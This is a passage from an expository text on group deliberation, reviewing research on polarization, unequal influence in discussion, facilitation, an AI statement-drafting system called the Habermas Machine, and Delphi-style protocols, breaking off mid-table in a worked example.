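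The two explanations make opposite predictions about a group that contains two opposing factions. If views shift because members compare themselves with their own side, the factions should move further apart. If views shift because members hear new arguments, the factions should move closer together, since each hears reasons it lacked. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments that created such groups with 455 undergraduates. The gap between the factions shrank greatly. The groups also showed the usual shift in the direction they leaned, but it was small by comparison. The gap shrank less on popular topics, presumably because people had already heard most of the arguments.

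In *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur, the main defenders of persuasive-arguments theory, argued that social comparison is neither necessary nor sufficient for polarization. They were replying to Sanders and Baron, who thought that comparison motivates people to shift their views and arguments make shifting easier. In a 1986 meta-analysis of the experiments on both explanations, Daniel Isenberg concluded that both processes contribute, with arguments generally having the larger effect. The two are hard to separate in ordinary discussion, since people who give a reason usually reveal which side they are on.

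Some of the shift may occur without new arguments or social comparison. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often group members talked about an issue and how often they heard others talk about it. Repeatedly expressing a view made people more extreme, especially in groups whose members took up and repeated one another's arguments. Sunstein and Hastie add that people who are unsure tend to be moderate, so agreement from others can make them more extreme by making them more confident.

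### When a stronger view is justified

Agreement should sometimes make people more confident. Suppose five doctors examine a patient separately, each starting from even odds that the patient has a certain disease. Each finds different evidence and ends up 70% sure that the patient has it. If their evidence is independent, each doctor's findings multiply the odds by 7/3. Together, the findings raise the odds to (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, so after sharing them, each doctor should be about 98.6% sure.

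But if all five are relying on the same blood test, their agreement adds nothing and they should stay at 70%. Most groups have some shared and some independent evidence, and they go wrong when they count shared or repeated evidence as new. People who joined a group because they already agreed with it should be especially careful, since they would have found agreement there whether or not the view was right.

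Independent evidence for a position more often justifies greater confidence in it than a move to a more extreme one. If five people separately estimate that an ox weighs 1,100 pounds, they have reason to be more confident in that figure but usually no reason to raise it to 1,200. (They might have one if each had cautiously lowered their estimate towards the weight of a typical ox.) Similarly, five people who each think a company deserves a modest fine have no obvious reason to agree on a large one.

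### Juries and like-minded citizens

In *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) tested whether discussion makes juries more extreme when they set punitive damages, which a defendant pays as punishment rather than compensation. They ran more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 jury-eligible citizens. The juries' awards were systematically higher than what the median juror had favored before deliberating. Schkade and colleagues call this a severity shift and attribute it to a "rhetorical asymmetry", in which people find arguments for a higher award more persuasive than arguments for a lower one.

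This differs slightly from group polarization, because a dollar scale has no midpoint to show which way a jury leans. If the asymmetry is real, it could raise the award even in a jury that wanted to be lenient. Part of the gap could also come from averaging. If six jurors favor $100,000, $200,000, $300,000, $400,000, $500,000 and $3 million, their median is $350,000 but their average is $750,000, so a jury that simply averaged the figures would seem to have become more severe. Either effect would make the defendant pay more than the typical juror thought right.

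*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) is the best-known study of like-minded groups. Its 63 participants came from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. They met in groups of about six, with others from their own city, to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Participants recorded their views privately before and after trying to reach a group decision.

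The Boulder residents became more liberal on all three issues, and the Colorado Springs residents became more conservative. Views within each group converged, while the gap between the two cities widened. Because the final answers were anonymous, people probably weren't just saying what their group wanted to hear. But the 63 participants made up only about ten groups, and since every group came from a single city, the experiment can't show what mixed groups would have done.

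Sunstein and Hastie find a similar pattern among US federal appeals judges, who sit in panels of three. Judges appointed by Democratic presidents vote much more liberally on panels made up entirely of Democratic appointees than on mixed panels, and Republican appointees vote more conservatively on all-Republican panels than on mixed ones. The difference could come from polarization on one-sided panels, moderation on mixed ones, or both.

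Polarization moves a group closer to the truth if its members already lean that way, but it also makes their shared errors worse. For example, Sunstein and Hastie note that people underestimate how long a task will take, and that groups do so even more than individuals.

### Evidence from deliberative polls

A deliberative poll brings together a random sample of citizens, assigns them at random to small groups, and surveys them before and after they discuss an issue. Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, looked for three kinds of distortion in 21 such polls. They examined 2,601 cases, each consisting of one group's views on one issue, and placed those views on a scale from 0 to 1.

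| | What it means | Share of cases | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | Members' views become less spread out | 59.5% | Standard deviation falls by 0.013 |
| Polarization | The group's average moves towards the nearer extreme | 45.4% | Average moves 0.022 the other way |
| Domination | The group's average moves towards the initial view of its male, better-educated or richer members | 44.7% to 48.5% | At most 0.015 in either direction |

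If discussion had no general tendency in either direction, each share would be about 50%. Only homogenization was more common than its opposite, and that tendency was very weak. The average participant moved by about a fifth of the scale, so the lack of a stronger pattern wasn't due to people refusing to change their minds.

Luskin and colleagues think the format explains much of the contrast with other studies. Participants receive balanced briefing materials and question experts, and moderators run the discussions. Organizers don't ask groups to reach a decision, and they discourage people from announcing which policy they favor. Random assignment also makes most groups mixed, which limits what the result can show about groups like those in Colorado.

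James Fishkin, who pioneered deliberative polling, co-wrote the paper, so independent tests would be valuable. Luskin and colleagues define success as bringing people closer to the attitudes they would hold with unlimited information and reflection, which resembles what an idealized-deliberation specification tries to define. They assume that these attitudes exist but can't observe them. Their results show that groups didn't move consistently in three suspicious directions, but don't show whether groups moved closer to those attitudes.

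They also suggest that a discussion with strong polarization "may not be much of a deliberation". Like Mercier and Landemore's narrow definition, this would keep failed deliberations from counting as deliberation. It's more informative to treat the format as a possible cause and ask whether like-minded groups behave differently under similar rules.

### Like-minded groups with rules

*Does enclave deliberation polarize opinions?* (Grönlund, Herne and Setälä, 2015) reports an experiment in Finland, which an earlier version of the paper, *Deliberation within and across Enclaves* (2013), describes in detail. The researchers surveyed adults around the city of Turku about immigration, excluded people with moderate views, and randomly assigned supporters and opponents to like-minded or mixed groups. The 207 participants, in groups of about eight, received a factual briefing and talked for about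 three hours under a moderator. Written rules asked them to give reasons and respect other opinions.

On a scale from 0 to 14, where higher scores are friendlier to immigration, opponents in mixed groups rose from 4.33 to 6.12. Opponents in like-minded groups also became friendlier, by 0.67 points, whereas polarization would have made them more hostile. Supporters polarized slightly in like-minded groups and hardly changed in mixed ones. Three weeks later, 34 of the 86 opponents had moved to the supporters' side of the scale, including 16 who had talked only with other opponents. Like-minded groups learned as much about immigration as mixed groups did.

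The shift among like-minded opponents is surprising, but discussion may not deserve all the credit. Grönlund and colleagues chose people whose first answers were away from the middle, and such answers tend to be more moderate the second time, partly by chance. In a control group that only filled in surveys, opponents also became slightly friendlier to immigration and supporters slightly less friendly. The small polarization among supporters is therefore more notable than it looks, since it went against this drift. The experiment also had no like-minded groups without rules, so it can't show that the rules prevented polarization. (A later section covers the evidence on that.)

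*What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?* (Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2017) used the same experiment to compare people who became more extreme with those who became more moderate. The two kinds of people had similar social backgrounds, thinking and emotions. Lindell and colleagues therefore dispute the common assumption that moderating is a good sign and polarizing a bad one. Their objection seems right, because a person can become more extreme after hearing a good argument, or more moderate just to avoid conflict.

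An experiment with a dictator game, in which one side decides how to divide money with another side that has no say, illustrates the second possibility. In *Deliberation in group decisions*, Jachimowicz and Puppe had people play alone and in groups, some like-minded and some mixed. Deliberation moderated choices in every condition, most of all for selfish people in mixed groups. Even groups of selfish people behaved less extremely than individuals. But the effect disappeared when people went back to deciding alone, which suggests that they had followed a norm of fairness or compromise in the group without changing their own views.

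### Who changed places

Most of these studies measure how a group's average shifted or how far apart its members ended up. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues argue in *Beyond Polarization* (2026) that such measures don't show who changed position. Suppose four people rate a policy from 0 to 10 and then have one of two discussions.

| | Before | After discussion A | After discussion B |
|---|---|---|---|
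| Maya | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Tom | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Lena | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Omar | 8 | 7 | 3 |

Both discussions halve the variance, because they end with the same four ratings. But in the first, everyone keeps their place in the order, while in the second, the strongest opponent and the strongest supporter trade places. Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, captures the difference:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

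Four people form six pairs. In discussion A, all six pairs keep their order, so τ is 1. In discussion B, only Tom and Lena keep their order and the other five pairs reverse, so τ is (1 − 5)/6, or −0.67. Goyal and colleagues call this reordering "opinion mixing", and a lower τ means more mixing.

Stanford researchers ran two online deliberative polls with Meta. The first, in 2022, had 6,342 participants in 32 countries and dealt with bullying and safety in virtual worlds. The second, in 2023, had 1,529 participants in four countries and dealt with generative AI. Participants read balanced briefings, questioned experts and talked in small groups, where an automated moderator limited each turn to 45 seconds. Randomly assigned control groups only answered the surveys given before and after the deliberation.

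| | 2022, with deliberation | 2022, surveys only | 2023, with deliberation | 2023, surveys only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median τ | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| Questions on which variance rose | 39% | 3% | 9% | 2% |

Deliberation produced more mixing than the surveys alone on 69 of 71 questions in 2022 and 41 of 44 in 2023. It increased the variance of people's views on some questions and reduced it on others, while variance almost always fell slightly among people who only answered the surveys twice. People with extreme views moved towards the middle a little more if they had deliberated.

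The mixing is consistent but small. A τ of 0.248 means that about 38% of pairs changed order, compared with 35% in the control group, so most of the reordering would have happened without deliberation.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that mixing reflects real reconsideration, because people who simply conform would keep their order. That is true within one group, but they calculated τ across all participants, who had talked in different groups. Suppose Maya rates a policy 6 in a group that averages 3, while Tom rates it 5 in a group that averages 8. If each moves halfway to their group's average, Maya drops to 4.5 and Tom rises to 6.5, so they change places through conformity alone. Confused or careless answers would also lower τ. Rank correlation therefore detects movement that variance misses, but not the reason for it.

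To look for causes, Goyal and colleagues analyzed the transcripts of a third event, held in 2021 with 38 US colleges and other post-secondary institutions. The event had 617 participants in 116 groups and no control group. OpenAI models scored 6,232 statements for justification, novelty, and support of the proposal under discussion, with support scored from 0 to 2. For each extra point of average support in a group's statements, its members' average opinion of the proposal rose by 1.6 points out of 10. Among members who had said nothing on that proposal, it rose by 1.2 points. The link was stronger in groups whose statements contained more justification, while novelty made no detectable difference.

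These results are observational, so some people may have changed their minds while reading the briefing and then spoken accordingly. The result for silent members makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, but a group's silent and talkative members may have reacted to the briefing in the same way. The measure of "justification" also scored whether a statement included examples or anecdotes. A vivid but misleading story could score well, so the finding doesn't show that people responded to sound reasoning.

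The result for novelty poses a problem for persuasive-arguments theory, which holds that people shift because they hear arguments that are new to them. But it doesn't refute the theory, because a listener may first take in a point when someone repeats it. The result also fits Brauer and colleagues' finding that repetition itself can strengthen views.

### When groups go to extremes

The wider literature is about evenly divided. *Deliberation and polarization* (Caluwaerts, Bernaerts and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 80 studies and reported that discussion increased polarization in 29 and reduced it in 31. But the studies defined polarization differently. Some measured movement towards one extreme, others a widening gap between two camps, and others hostility between groups. Discussion reduced hostility in 54% of the studies that measured it, but reduced polarization of ideas in only 34%.

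The results also varied with the kind of discussion:

| Studies of | Number of studies | Polarization increased | Polarization decreased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded groups | 11 | 64% | 27% |
| Mixed groups | 42 | 26% | 55% |
| Groups with a facilitator | 46 | 24% | 52% |
| Groups without a facilitator | 25 | 56% | 16% |

These differences are large, but they don't isolate the effect of any one feature. Political scientists tend to study mixed groups with facilitators and briefing materials, and 59% of their studies found less polarization. Social psychologists more often study short discussions without facilitators or briefing materials, and 58% of their studies found more. Researchers in each field may also find it easier to publish results their colleagues expect. Of the 80 studies, 71 measured the effect immediately after the discussion, so they can't show whether it lasted.

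Groups are most consistently at risk of becoming more extreme when their members already lean the same way and hear mostly arguments for that side. Leaning the same way isn't enough by itself, as the Finnish opponents of immigration showed. Pressure to agree on a decision probably adds to the risk, as does a strong shared identity, which makes people more reluctant to contradict one another. Mixed groups are safer mainly because their members supply the arguments that like-minded groups lack (a later section covers how to choose the mix). Few people get that protection outside organized events, because they mostly discuss politics with people who already agree with them.

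## Unequal influence, facilitation and turn-taking

A mixed group benefits from its wider range of arguments only if members voice them and others take them seriously. In most discussions, a few members do much of the talking and have much of the influence. Whether this makes the group's judgment worse depends on what is unequal.

Suppose a town committee of five has twenty minutes to decide whether an old footbridge is safe. One member, Nora, is a structural engineer. Another, Victor, is a retired executive who knows little about bridges but has chaired many meetings.

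- **Speaking time** is unequal if Victor talks for twelve of the twenty minutes.
- **Influence** is unequal if the decision depends more on Victor's view than on anyone else's. This is hard to measure, because an observer would have to know what the committee would have decided if Victor had thought otherwise.
- **Influence fails to track knowledge** if the committee follows Victor about the bridge when Nora knows more.

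The accuracy of a group's decision depends on whether influence goes to the people who know most. If Nora speaks for one minute, describes a cracked support and convinces everyone, both speaking time and influence are very unequal, but the decision is probably better for it. The group may still get the answer wrong if the chair gives each member four minutes and they all then vote with Victor. Equal speaking time can still matter for fairness, since people have some claim to be heard on decisions that affect them.

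Researchers measure equality in discussion in different ways, and Myers and Mendelberg (2013) contrast two of them in *Political Deliberation*. One is to compare how long women and men talk. The other, which Myers used, is to test whether a piece of information has the same influence whoever brings it up. Only the second would detect a committee that ignores a warning about a crack when a woman gives it but takes the same warning seriously from a man.

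### How some members gain sway

Sociologists attribute much unequal influence to status expectations. Before anyone has contributed, members guess who will be good at the task from traits such as sex, age, job and manner, whether or not these are relevant. They then give those people more chances to speak, listen to them more charitably and defer to them sooner. As a result, those people contribute more, which seems to confirm the guess. In a 1957 study of mock juries, Fred Strodtbeck, Rita James and Charles Hawkins found that men and people with higher-status jobs talked more, had more influence and seemed more competent to the other jurors.

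The setting affects these expectations too. Polletta and Chen (2011) argue in *Gender and Public Talk* that most settings for public political talk are masculine by default, although some borrow their style from fields such as social work and psychotherapy. A way of speaking that earns respect in one forum may therefore count against the speaker in another.

Groups can also mistake confidence for competence. In 2009, Cameron Anderson and Gavin Kilduff had groups of four solve math problems from a business-school entrance exam. Members with dominant personalities had more influence, and the others thought them more competent than their skill justified. They earned this reputation mostly by speaking up and offering answers, rather than by bullying. On 94% of the problems, the group's final answer was the first one anyone proposed. The first answer may often have been right, but the result shows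 how much a group's decision can depend on who speaks first.

Talking a lot also makes people look like leaders. Neil MacLaren and colleagues found in 2020 that speaking time predicted who emerged as a group's leader, even after they controlled for intelligence, personality and gender. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) asked members of five-person groups to name the most influential person. Their statistical model implies that someone who did 30% of the talking would get about three times as many votes as an otherwise similar person who did 10%. Part of this link may arise because groups ask people they already respect to say more.

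### Sanders's objection

The political scientist Lynn Sanders argued in *Against Deliberation* (1997) that these inequalities undermine the democratic case for discussion. Deliberation, as its supporters usually describe it, rewards calm, general, well-ordered argument. People with more education and professional experience have had more practice at this, so the rules favor them while appearing neutral. An angry tenant who describes a winter without heating may have the most relevant thing to say and still seem to be deliberating badly. Training people in argument would not fully solve the problem, since listeners may discount what some people say however well they say it. Sanders wanted more room for testimony, in which people describe their own experience in their own way.

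Many supporters of deliberation have accepted part of this. Myers and Mendelberg report that theorists now count questions and evidence as contributions and, more controversially, also count personal testimony, stories and expressions of emotion. This makes it easier for the tenant to take part, but it doesn't remove the inequality, because some people are better than others at telling stories. A moving story can also mislead a group about how common a problem is.

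Another reply is that advantaged members don't always get their way. Luskin and colleagues' study of deliberative polls, for example, found that groups didn't generally move towards the initial views of their richer, male or better-educated members. That is reassuring about outcomes in those polls, but it doesn't show that everyone was heard, because a group could ignore everything a woman said and still end up near her opinion.

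Sanders and the defenders of deliberation could both be right, about different kinds of groups. Karpowitz and colleagues designed their experiment to find out which conditions produce inequality.

### Who talks under which voting rule

Karpowitz and colleagues randomly assigned 470 people to 94 groups of five, with anywhere from no women to five. Each group ran as follows:

1. Members privately answered questions about their views.
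2. They learned that they would later earn money through an unspecified task, and that the group had to choose the "most just" way of sharing it out. The options included letting everyone keep what they earned, guaranteeing a minimum and splitting everything equally.
3. They talked without a moderator, for about 25 minutes on average, while a separate audio track recorded each person.
4. They voted by secret ballot. A roll of the dice had determined whether the decision needed a majority or had to be unanimous.
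5. They privately named the most influential member, then earned their money by correcting spelling errors.

In a group of five, an equal share of the talking is 20%. The table shows the average share per person in the mixed groups.

| Women in the group | Majority rule: each woman | Majority rule: each man | Unanimity: each woman | Unanimity: each man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 21.8% | 17.9% | 20.5% |
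| 2 | 16.6% | 22.2% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 25.5% | 17.3% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 20.4% | 18.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

Under majority rule, a lone woman spoke only about 60% as much as each man, and women reached an equal share only when there were four of them. Under unanimity, the gap in speaking time was small when women were outnumbered but grew as their numbers rose. Karpowitz and colleagues explain that a majority can ignore a minority whose votes it doesn't need, whereas unanimity makes every vote necessary. That protects anyone who is outnumbered, including men. With this protection, a lone woman got close to an equal share, while a lone man took almost 29%.

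Women spoke less whether or not most of the group shared their preference, and they talked longest in groups made up entirely of women. Both findings are evidence against the idea that women spoke less simply because someone else had already made their point.

Votes for most influential member followed the same pattern. The last column below shows roughly how often a woman would have come first if every member had an equal chance.

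| | A woman came first | Expected with equal chances |
|---|---|---|
| Women outnumbered, majority rule | 13% | 29% |
| Women outnumbered, unanimity | 25% | 28% |
| Women in the majority, majority rule | 73% | 71% |
| Women in the majority, unanimity | 53% | 69% |

No lone woman in a majority-rule group ever ranked first in influence. Differences in speaking time accounted for about 59% of the effect on influence, so the rest must have come from other factors, such as how people reacted when women spoke. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant examined interruptions. When women were few and the group decided by majority rule, the interruptions they received were more often negative than positive, and these women then lost influence in both their own eyes and other people's. Under unanimity, or when there were many women, positive interruptions were more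 common than negative ones.

Karpowitz and colleagues advise groups to use unanimity when women are outnumbered and majority rule when women are a large majority. The evidence for the overall pattern is good, but each combination of rule and composition had only six to ten groups, so the individual percentages are uncertain. Groups with three women under majority rule don't fit the theory well, since those women were in the majority and still spoke much less than the men. All the participants were also white and discussed the same subject, which many people regard as a masculine one. The study measured who spoke and who seemed influential, but not whether any group chose well. (A later section covers how unanimity affects accuracy.)

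### Do equal turns make a group smarter?

The best-known evidence that equality improves performance comes from Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*. They gave 192 groups of two to five people a range of tasks, including visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgments and planning a shopping trip. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the statistical factor behind this general intelligence. Woolley and colleagues found a similar factor for groups, which they called *c*. It accounted for 43% to 44% of the variation in groups' scores and predicted how well they later did at checkers or an architectural design task. Members' average intelligence was a much weaker predictor.

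Some of the groups wore electronic badges that recorded who was speaking. Groups in which a few people took most of the turns had lower *c* scores, with a correlation of −0.41. The experiment didn't assign any groups to take equal turns, so it doesn't prove that teams should share out the talking equally, though many people have cited it as proof. Groups may talk more evenly because several members have something useful to say. When Woolley and colleagues considered turn-taking together with the share of women and members' skill at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, only skill at reading emotions was statistically significant.

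Researchers still disagree about whether *c* exists. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalyzed six samples and concluded that the evidence for a general factor was too weak. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) then combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups and found strong support for the factor. It also found that how a group worked together predicted *c* better than its members' skill did.

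But these were the research team's own studies. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, found that every attempt to reproduce the factor by Woolley or her collaborators had succeeded, while every independent attempt had failed at least partly. Different tasks may explain some of this, since groups seem to show a general ability more clearly on problems with a definite solution than on open-ended ones. The medium may also matter, but the results conflict. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* reports a general factor in groups that communicated only by text, whereas an LSE article, *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups*, describes an experiment that found none.

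The turn-taking result has replicated less well than the factor itself. *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) tested 29 groups of students and found that those with less equal turns did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.19. That could easily be chance, but with a sample of this size the plausible range for the correlation is about −0.2 to 0.5, which excludes the original −0.41. In *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025), equal turns didn't predict how well 105 pairs did on reasoning problems, while the members' own intelligence and confidence did. The pairs that improved most by working together had less equal turns than the weakest pairs.

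Blanchard and colleagues' result makes sense for problems with demonstrable answers, because the partner who sees the solution needs to explain it while the other mostly listens. It may not carry over to larger groups or to tasks where each member holds different facts. Still, the evidence doesn't support a general rule that equal turns make groups smarter. Groups probably gain from hearing everyone who has something to add, and the turns this requires can range from very equal to very unequal.

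### Round-robins, queues and prompts

The simplest way to equalize speaking is a round-robin, in which each member speaks once before anyone speaks twice. Nobody has to compete for the floor, so Nora can mention the crack even if Victor would otherwise have talked through the whole meeting. But members speak in a fixed order, and later speakers may copy earlier ones, as in a cascade. If everyone writes down a view first, each member has something of their own to report.

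A speaking queue is more flexible. The Stanford platform that Goyal and colleagues drew on uses 45-second turns and shows everyone in a room of about 5 to 12 people who is waiting to speak. The group can also vote to move to the next item. According to Goyal and colleagues, earlier research found that people can take turns as evenly in online discussions as in face-to-face ones.

If a group limits the length of turns but not their number, people who constantly rejoin the queue can still take most of the turns. Half an hour has room for about 40 turns of 45 seconds, or four each in a group of ten. Short turns also suit some contributions better than others. Nora can report a crack in 45 seconds, but she may need several minutes to explain why a crack in that particular place is dangerous.

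Queues don't help people who never join them, so some systems also prompt quiet members. In 2021, Soomin Kim and colleagues tested a chatbot that did this, with 64 people in 12 online chat groups. When the chatbot invited quiet members to speak, members contributed more evenly and the group's conclusion was closer to what they privately thought. The experiment was small, but the second finding suggests that the prompts brought out views the group would otherwise have overlooked. However, people who have nothing to add may feel obliged to speak when prompted, and prompting them doesn't ensure that the others will listen.

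### What facilitators change

A human facilitator can combine all these methods and adjust them as the discussion develops. They might cut Victor off, ask Nora to finish her explanation, and check whether anyone disagrees before the group moves on. But Karpowitz and colleagues note that moderators often focus on airing different views rather than on sharing out time and influence, and tend not to think about gender at all.

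Rules and facilitation may also help prevent like-minded groups from becoming more extreme. In *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?*, Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund (2019) compared like-minded groups that talked freely with others that had a facilitator and followed deliberative norms, a comparison the Finnish experiment on immigration had lacked. The groups that talked freely became more extreme, but the facilitated groups did not.

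Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues (2018) likewise report in *Samtal om svenskan*, on discussions about the Swedish language in Finland, that moderated rules counteract polarization. The two papers share several researchers and probably draw on the same experiment, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Comparing free discussion with a package of rules and facilitation also can't show which part counteracted polarization. Either written rules without anyone to enforce them or a skilled facilitator without written rules might have achieved the same result.

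Giving one person this much control creates a new source of unequal influence. A facilitator who privately thinks the bridge is safe can sway the group without saying so, by calling on the optimists first, asking the pessimists harder questions, leaving the crack out of the summary, or ending the discussion when the optimists are ahead. They may do all this without realizing it.

In 2004, São Tomé and Príncipe held a national consultation on how to spend its expected oil money, and organizers randomly assigned leaders to local discussion groups. Macartan Humphreys, William Masters and Martin Sandbu found that a group's conclusions depended heavily on who led it. Because the assignment was random, the leaders were unlikely to have simply ended up with groups that already agreed with them.

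When groups have different facilitators, organizers can look for this problem by comparing the groups' results, and opposite biases may partly cancel. An automated facilitator applies the same rules to every group, which removes differences in facilitation between groups but repeats any bias in all of them. If the program always invites supporters of a proposal to speak first, comparing the groups won't reveal the effect. Organizers would have to run some groups with a different program or with the speaking order reversed.

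### An AI that drafts the group's statement

A facilitator manages a discussion without deciding its substance. Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, gave an AI a larger role, which was to write a statement that a group could endorse. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that the better argument should prevail in public debate. It works as follows:

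1. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, based on what that person wrote. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the best drafts.
4. The members rank the selected drafts themselves and write critiques of the winner.
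5. The AI produces revised statements in the same way. The members rank these too, and finally choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The process takes about 15 minutes per question. Everyone contributes in writing, so nobody can interrupt anyone else and no one has to speak first.

Across experiments with 5,734 participants, people preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as more informative, clearer and less biased. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's summary, *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, reports that they preferred the AI's statements in 56% of cases, a modest advantage given that 50% would mean no preference. The AI was also much faster. Groups were less divided after using the AI, but groups whose members only read one another's opinions were not. Tessler and colleagues found similar results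 in a virtual citizens' assembly with a demographically representative sample of the UK.

The voting rule gives majorities a lot of power over the AI's common-ground statement. If three members of a group of five have the same favorite draft, it beats every other draft head-to-head and wins, however much the other two dislike it. But the critiques give the minority a second chance to influence the statement. The first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, and the revised ones gave the minority more than proportional weight. According to the Harvard summary, the AI's statements presented the majority position better than human mediators' did, with no significant difference in how well they included the minority's.

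The Habermas Machine may move some of the inequality Sanders described from speech to writing. Hesitant speech can't affect the AI, but the AI has to infer each member's preferences from a short piece of writing. If it does this less accurately for people who write poorly or in nonstandard English, the simulated vote misrepresents them. The real vote afterwards gives some protection, but people can choose only among the drafts they see.

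Another objection is that people miss something by not talking to one another. *Computation and Deliberation*, a blog post published by Communications of the ACM, calls the results statistically sound but argues that AI should enhance the human and relational side of democratic participation. Members of a jury or assembly can ask each other questions, see that an opponent is sincere, and learn to live with a decision they dislike. People who submit written opinions to a machine have less opportunity to do this. That seems a good reason not to replace assemblies with the Habermas Machine, but a weaker reason not to use it in place of an opinion poll.

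The main limitation for accuracy is that the system aims at endorsement. A vague statement can win wide support by leaving out whatever people disagree about, and a misinformed group may endorse a clear summary of its shared mistake. If Nora's four colleagues all believe the bridge is safe, the most widely endorsed statement may well say that it is. Her critique might get the crack mentioned, but the procedure doesn't check whether the crack exists.

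### What equality costs when knowledge is unequal

Giving everyone equal influence can waste expertise. Suppose the committee has to estimate how heavy a load the bridge can carry, and the members' errors are independent. Nora's typical error (standard deviation) is 1 ton, while each of the other four members has a typical error of 4 tons. The most accurate weighted average gives each person a weight proportional to 1 divided by the square of their typical error. That is 1 for Nora and 1/16 for each of the others, so Nora gets 80% of the weight and the others get 5% each.

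| Weights | Typical error of the committee's estimate |
|---|---|
| 20% each | 1.6 tons |
| Nora 80%, the others 5% each | 0.9 tons |
| Victor 80%, the others 5% each | 3.2 tons |

Equal weights produce nearly twice the error of the best weights, and the committee would have done better to ask only Nora. But giving Victor Nora's weight is far worse than weighting everyone equally. Giving one member 80% of the weight has a lower average squared error than equal weights only if the committee picks the right person more than about 81% of the time. A committee might choose that accurately if it can check members' credentials or past estimates, but probably not if it relies on who sounds confident. Equal weights are therefore a sensible default when nobody can tell who the expert is.

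Giving members equal speaking time has much smaller drawbacks than giving their opinions equal weight, and it can help the group find out whom to trust. A five-member committee can hear from each member for two minutes, learn that one of them has inspected bridges for twenty years, and spend the remaining ten minutes questioning her. Keeping speaking time equal after that discovery would waste most of those ten minutes.

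Expertise also covers only some questions. Nora's opinion deserves extra weight on how much the bridge can carry, but not on whether the town should pay to repair it or to keep the library open. If the committee treats both as one decision, members who rightly trust her engineering can easily give her extra influence over the town's priorities.

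## Delphi and other protocols that begin with private judgment

Groups can limit cascades and the influence of rank by having members write down their judgments before anyone speaks. Several protocols begin this way but differ in how much members learn about one another's views afterwards.

### Four procedures

Delphi is a method of repeated anonymous judgments with feedback between rounds. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, which advised the US Air Force, developed it in the 1950s. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, presented it as a way to obtain the most reliable consensus from a panel of experts. The classic version works as follows:

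1. An organizer sends a question to the panel members, who never meet.
2. Each member privately returns an answer, usually with reasons.
3. The organizer sends everyone a summary without names. It typically gives the median and the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the answers.
4. Members answer again. The organizer asks anyone outside the middle half to revise their answer or defend it.
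5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat for a set number of rounds or until the answers settle. The median of the last round is the group's answer.

Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, describes a version with four questionnaires.

The nominal group technique, which Andrew Van de Ven and André Delbecq published in 1971, keeps everyone in one room. At first the members are a group in name only, because they work without talking. It suits groups that need to produce and rank ideas:

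1. Members silently write down their ideas.
2. They take turns reading out one idea at a time until the full list is on display.
3. The group discusses each idea.
4. Members privately rank the ideas, and the organizer adds up the rankings.

Estimate-talk-estimate is a similar procedure for choosing a number:

1. Members privately write down an estimate.
2. They discuss the question face to face.
3. They privately write down a final estimate, and the organizer takes the average or median.

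IDEA takes its name from its four steps:

1. **Investigate.** Members research the question alone. They give a low estimate, a high estimate and a best guess, and state how sure they are that the truth lies between the first two.
2. **Discuss.** A facilitator shows everyone's estimates without names. Members compare evidence and check that they all understood the question in the same way.
3. **Estimate.** Members privately give new estimates.
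4. **Aggregate.** The organizer combines these mathematically.

| | What stays private | What members share | Names | Reasons | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Who gave each answer | A summary of each round | Hidden | Usually, in writing | After a set number of rounds, or when answers settle |
| Nominal group technique | The final rankings | Ideas and discussion | Visible, except in the ranking | Spoken | After the ranking |
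| Estimate-talk-estimate | The final estimates | Discussion, often including first estimates | Visible in discussion | Spoken | After the second estimate |
| IDEA | Who gave each estimate | All first estimates, then discussion | Hidden on estimates | Written or spoken | After the second estimate |

IDEA also has a different aim from the original Delphi. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used IDEA to score emerging issues, explains that participants try to agree on what terms mean but do not seek consensus on the answer.

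### One question, two rounds

Suppose a town uses the Delphi method to ask seven people how many visitors its new library will have in its first month. Each person may give a reason for their estimate.

| Member | Round 1 | Reason | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | The old library had 900 a month | 1,800 |
| B | 1,500 | | 2,000 |
| C | 1,800 | | 2,100 |
| D | 2,000 | | 2,300 |
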